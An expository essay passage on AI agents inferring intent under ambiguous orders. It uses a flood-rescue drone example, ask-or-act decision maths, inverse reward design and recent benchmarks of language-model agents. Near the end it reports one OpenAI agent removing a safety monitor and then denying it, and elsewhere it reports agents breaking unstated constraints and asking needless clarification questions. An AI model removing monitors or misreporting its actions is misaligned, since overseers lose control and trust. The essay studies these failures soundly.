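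Hornig and Mirsky argue that the best strategies for both sides will reach the goal if a safe route to it exists. Their model assumes that the assistant can always recognise a harmful action and that the surroundings do not change, but neither assumption holds in a flood. A drone that has to hover also uses energy while it waits. The flight to B and back takes all 60 of the drone's energy units, so if it pauses for new orders after take-off, it cannot complete the trip. Any objection would have to reach the coordinator before take-off.

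## Asking, reporting back and inferring what was meant

An agent that is unsure what its orders mean can ask. Asking is one of several safeguards that treat the stated objective as evidence of what the coordinator meant, not as a full definition of success. An agent built this way considers more than one interpretation and looks for further evidence before it commits to a plan.

### When a question is worth asking

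Suppose an agent has two readings of its orders and gives the less likely one a probability of q. Acting on the wrong reading costs 1. A question that settles the matter costs c, for example because people wait longer for help. If the agent acts on the more likely reading, its expected cost is q, and if it asks first, its cost is c. It should therefore ask when:

q > c

With q = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.3 from acting at once and 0.1 from asking. In the flood mission, taking "help" to mean "reach the most people" when the coordinator meant "save those in danger" added 2.1 expected deaths. If a loss of 1 represents those 2.1 deaths, the delay from asking adds 0.21 expected deaths and the answer prevents 0.63, for a net reduction of 0.42.

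An answer may also fail to settle which reading was meant. If it settles this with probability r, the agent should ask only when rq > c, which here requires r to be above one third. Sometimes the agent can avoid asking by choosing a plan that works under both readings. A drone that doesn't know whether the coordinator wants to see the water or the people can take the low photographs, which show both but use 20 extra units of charge.

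The rule uses the agent's own estimate of q, which may be badly wrong. Suppose coordinators who write "help" mean "save those in danger" 30% of the time, but the agent estimates the probability at 1%. Since 0.01 is less than 0.1, it never asks. Its mistakes then cause an average loss of 0.3 per mission, three times the loss from asking.

The rule also assumes that somebody can answer. If the radio link is down, the agent might have to fly back into range to ask, which raises c. With only two readings, q cannot exceed 0.5, so once c is above 0.5 the agent will act without asking, however unsure it is. It could ask before take-off, but it may not know then whether the answer will matter. In a mild flood, the drone would fly to districts A and C under either reading of "help". If s is the probability that the readings will lead to different flights, asking early is worthwhile when sq > c. With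 the same figures, s must also be above one third.

### Briefing the plan back

In a military back-brief, before acting, a subordinate explains to the commander how they plan to carry out the mission. The commander can then spot a misreading even if the subordinate is sure they understood.

Suppose the flood agent misreads its mission 30% of the time and never detects the error. Acting on a wrong reading counts as a loss of 1 and a back-brief as a loss of 0.1, and the coordinator notices a wrong reading 80% of the time. The average loss with a back-brief is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.3 if the agent acts without one.

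The agent's brief would have to describe consequences. If it only repeated "help the people cut off by the water", the coordinator would agree with every word and learn nothing. For the second flight, a useful brief might contain:

| Item | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|
| Reading of "help" | Number of people contacted |
| Plan | Visit A and C, using all 60 units of energy |
| Forecast | 65 people contacted, 0.9 deaths averted |
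| Left out | 6 people in B, each with a 50% risk of death |
| Best plan under another reading | Visit B, averting 3.0 deaths |
| If A turns out to be empty | Continue to C |

The fourth row is probably the most useful, because a coordinator who has never thought about the definition of "help" will still notice that the drone is leaving six people in serious danger.

Holder's 2017 review for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, covers military research on intent. It describes an experiment that compared statements of intent prescribing courses of action with statements giving priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Explicit priorities led to more shared interpretation and better adaptation. An agent's brief should therefore include the priorities behind its plan as well as the plan itself. Holder also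 cites Shattuck, who divides the sharing of intent into formulation, communication, interpretation and implementation. Army training concentrates on formulation, whereas a back-brief mainly tests interpretation.

A back-brief covers the plan, so it does not guarantee good decisions once events overtake it. In Shattuck's study, only about half of the company commanders' responses to such events matched what their superiors wanted. An agent could reduce this problem by simulating many possible events and showing the coordinator the few in which its interpretations of the intent lead to the most different actions. The coordinator still has to know enough to object. If nobody has told the coordinator about the residents' handheld radios, a brief that lists the relay's frequency will look harmless.

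### Inverse reward design

An agent can also infer what people meant from the circumstances in which they wrote its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a formal way to do this. A reward function scores an agent's behaviour, and designers usually write one with particular situations in mind. The paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to results they actually want in the environment they were considering.

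In the formula, a reward is a set of weights on features of the world, such as the amount of grass a robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, M̃ the environment the designer had in mind, and w a candidate for the weights the designer truly holds. The probability of each candidate is:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot considers the written reward. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot would meet if it followed w̃ in M̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true standard. β measures how skilled the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. A candidate therefore gains probability if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under that candidate, compared with the behaviour other rewards would produce.

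In the paper's main example, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but it later meets lava, which her reward does not cover. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava. Alice's maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w) in the formula. The written reward is therefore no evidence about that weight, and the robot should remain as unsure about it as it was before seeing the reward.

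The robot can still enter the lava even if it is unsure of the weights, because maximising expected reward would make it behave as though the average of the possible weights were correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it sample several sets of weights and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. They trained it on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested it on maps with 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature that identified it.

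They then removed that feature, so the robot had only a list of 50 raw measurements for each cell. It still avoided lava if the designer's reward used those measurements directly. It did worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target and the reward used those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so it was harder for the robot to find weights that matched the behaviour the reward produced, and it also had to estimate its uncertainty about those weights. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on Alice's maps but different readings later. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified, since Alice's maps gave no evidence of which sensor she would trust.

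A hypothetical version of the flood mission shows how much the designers' expectations matter. Suppose the designers score the agent by the number of people it contacts. They might want to maximize contacts, or they might want to prevent deaths and have used contacts as a convenient measure. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the possibility that they want to prevent deaths. It assumes that they chose between counting contacts and counting deaths averted, and it sets β to 1.

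If the designers were thinking of a mild flood, with a 10% risk of death in district B, both scores would send the drone to A and C. Their choice then says nothing about what they wanted, and the probability stays at 0.3. If they were thinking of a severe flood, with a 50% risk in B, counting contacts would avert 0.9 deaths and counting deaths averted would avert 3.0. The chance that designers who wanted to prevent deaths would still count contacts is:

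exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(3.0)) ≈ 0.11

Designers who wanted contacts would almost certainly count them. The probability that these designers wanted to prevent deaths therefore falls to:

0.3 × 0.11 / (0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.045

Suppose the agent faces a severe flood and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. If its designers were thinking of mild floods, the agent should ask, since 0.3 is more than 0.1. If they were thinking of severe floods, it should act without asking. Inverse reward design can thus correct some overconfidence, because it gives the agent a reason to doubt its objective in situations that its designers did not consider.

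The paper acknowledges the method's limits. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. The true objective must also be among the candidates or close to one of them. If every candidate values only the number of surveyed districts, the agent cannot infer that it should go to the people in the school. The designer model assumes fairly simple errors, but real designers may all make the same mistake. The paper predicts that agents will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

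*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to inverse reward design, uses the same inference to choose informative questions for the designer. In recent theoretical work on catastrophic outcomes, Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent does not know the true reward, and they model the written reward as a random approximation of it. Unlike inverse reward design, their model gives no special role to the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that, for any given true reward, the written one carries no further information about the environment.

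### Estimating how an operator wants the work done

Schneider (2020) applied inference to military operators in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Schneider observes that most earlier work estimated what an operator intends to do. The dissertation's framework, Operationalized Intent, estimates how the operator wants a task done. It consists mainly of a hierarchy of quality goals, whose priorities can change with the situation, and a list of constraints on execution.

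In the flood mission, the quality goals might be speed, detailed photographs and low energy use, and a constraint might require the drone to keep some charge in reserve. If the agent estimates that the coordinator currently values detail more than saving energy, it should take the low pass over district B, even though the statement of intent permits the high one.

Schneider tested the idea with people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Participants ranked the quality goals at several points during each trial, while disturbances gave them reasons to change their priorities. An algorithm then estimated these rankings from data about the trial. The dissertation reports "heuristically acceptable accuracy", meaning the estimates met rule-of-thumb thresholds for how close two rankings should be. Nine goals can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 ways, so closeness is a more sensible test than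 an exact match.

Based on the study, this kind of real-time estimation looks feasible, as Schneider also says. But the study doesn't show that teams perform better when agents act on the estimates. The flood agent also couldn't learn from a ranking of speed, detail and energy use whose lives the coordinator wanted it to save first.

### Whether language-model agents ask

In recent experiments, language models often proceeded without asking about gaps in their instructions, even though they know enough about ordinary requests to notice many such gaps and so seem well suited to asking. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and producing reports. They wrote one complete version of each task and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each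 of five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and working text, for a total of 20,160 runs.

An evaluator checked separately whether the agent had finished the intended task and whether it had obeyed the intended constraints, including any that the instructions left out. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version.

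| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
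| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke an intended constraint in every task they finished. This result partly reflects the design, because the researchers added tools that could break the rules and then judged the agents by rules nobody had given them. Agents could not be expected to guess those rules, but they could have asked what they were allowed to use, and they rarely did. Estimated compliance would have been 98.7% if agents had asked in every run. The actual estimate was 9.4%, so they can have asked in at most about one run in ten.

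Answers would have helped much more with missing goals, where an agent can see that it doesn't know what to produce. A missing constraint leaves no visible gap in the task, so the agent has no reason to raise its estimate of q. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Designers can therefore influence how often an agent asks without changing its model. Doing well on complete instructions didn't predict doing well on incomplete ones. The two GPT models led on the complete tasks but came last on average across the incomplete versions.

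Agents that write research reports have a similar weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined how three junior researchers revised their questions to such an agent over two weeks. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final one added something missing from the first: the scope in 45% of pairs, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33% (some first questions lacked more than one of these). The team then removed the same kinds of information from established test questions and gave both versions to three agents.

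The answers to incomplete questions met the original needs less well, especially when scope or terminology was missing, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Checking only the citations would therefore not have caught well-supported answers to the wrong question.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses into three groups: asking the user, stating an assumption and continuing, or showing no awareness that anything was missing. All three agents most often showed no awareness, and when they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness. The agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, so this does not prove that stating an assumption does harm. But an assumption first stated in the finished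 report comes too late to work as a back-brief.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) ran a more extreme test, replacing the task description with "xxxx". It used 400 moments from three simulated environments and took ten responses per moment from each model. The models could see what had happened so far and could either act or ask a question, but they still often produced ordinary actions. The history may have suggested a sensible next step in some cases, but a model that continues with an unreadable task can't be relied on to recognize when its orders are unclear.

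Agents that ask for clarification may ask badly. *LHAW* (2026) let agents question a simulated user during long tasks and used another language model to judge the questions. By that model's judgment, GPT-5.2 sought needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, 26% of trials had too little clarification, compared with 48% among failed tasks. In the ask-or-act rule, needless questions raise c and poor ones lower r.

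Training can improve this. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied incomplete software requests and trained a model to ask for information that was relevant to the task and that the user could probably supply. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The simulated user answered before the work began, which is easier to arrange than an answer in the middle of a mission.

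### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI now describes something close to this approach as its policy. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of how its models should behave, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits set by the company and under human oversight, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. "Ordinarily" leaves room for other evidence when instructions don't address a situation. OpenAI's stated reason is that models need good judgement in such situations.

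The policy also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out a consequence that the user seems to have missed, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made. The flood agent would therefore tell the coordinator that district C is empty and suggest the school in D.

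Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The document is also a statement of aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Auditing an inferred intent

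An auditor can compare a drone's route with a locked statement of intent. An inferred intent is harder to check, because it may exist only inside the agent and can change during the flight. If the drone skips district C and visits the school instead, the auditor has to decide whether the drone correctly inferred what the coordinator meant or substituted a goal of its own. Schneider similarly criticizes associate systems, an older kind of assistant for pilots and other operators, for storing their model of the operator's intent in a structure that users cannot easily inspect, which makes it hard to correct when it is wrong.

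Supporters of inference can reply that a literal agent interprets its orders too. Somebody decided that a completed route counts as a survey, and that decision is just as hard to find if it is buried in code. An agent that infers intent can at least record its candidate readings, their probabilities and the evidence for each. Suppose the flood agent's record shows that it assumed its designers had considered severe floods, put the chance of a wrong reading at 4.5%, and therefore did not ask. The auditor can look up the designers' tests, find that they covered only mild floods, and conclude that the figure should have been 30%.

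The record has to be accurate, and a language model's own account may not be. Constantin mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Conventional software should therefore log the actions and, where possible, calculate the probabilities.

Designers can also keep the stated intent as a limit and use inference only to choose among the plans that satisfy it. Of the 48 survey plans open to the flood agent, it could favour the six that photograph every district from low altitude. An auditor could still check the route against the statement. The agent could not replace the survey of an empty district C with a flight to D, so when it lacks the energy for both, it has to ask. If the link might be down by then, the coordinator has to decide before take-off whether the agent may depart from the statement, and how sure it must be to do so.
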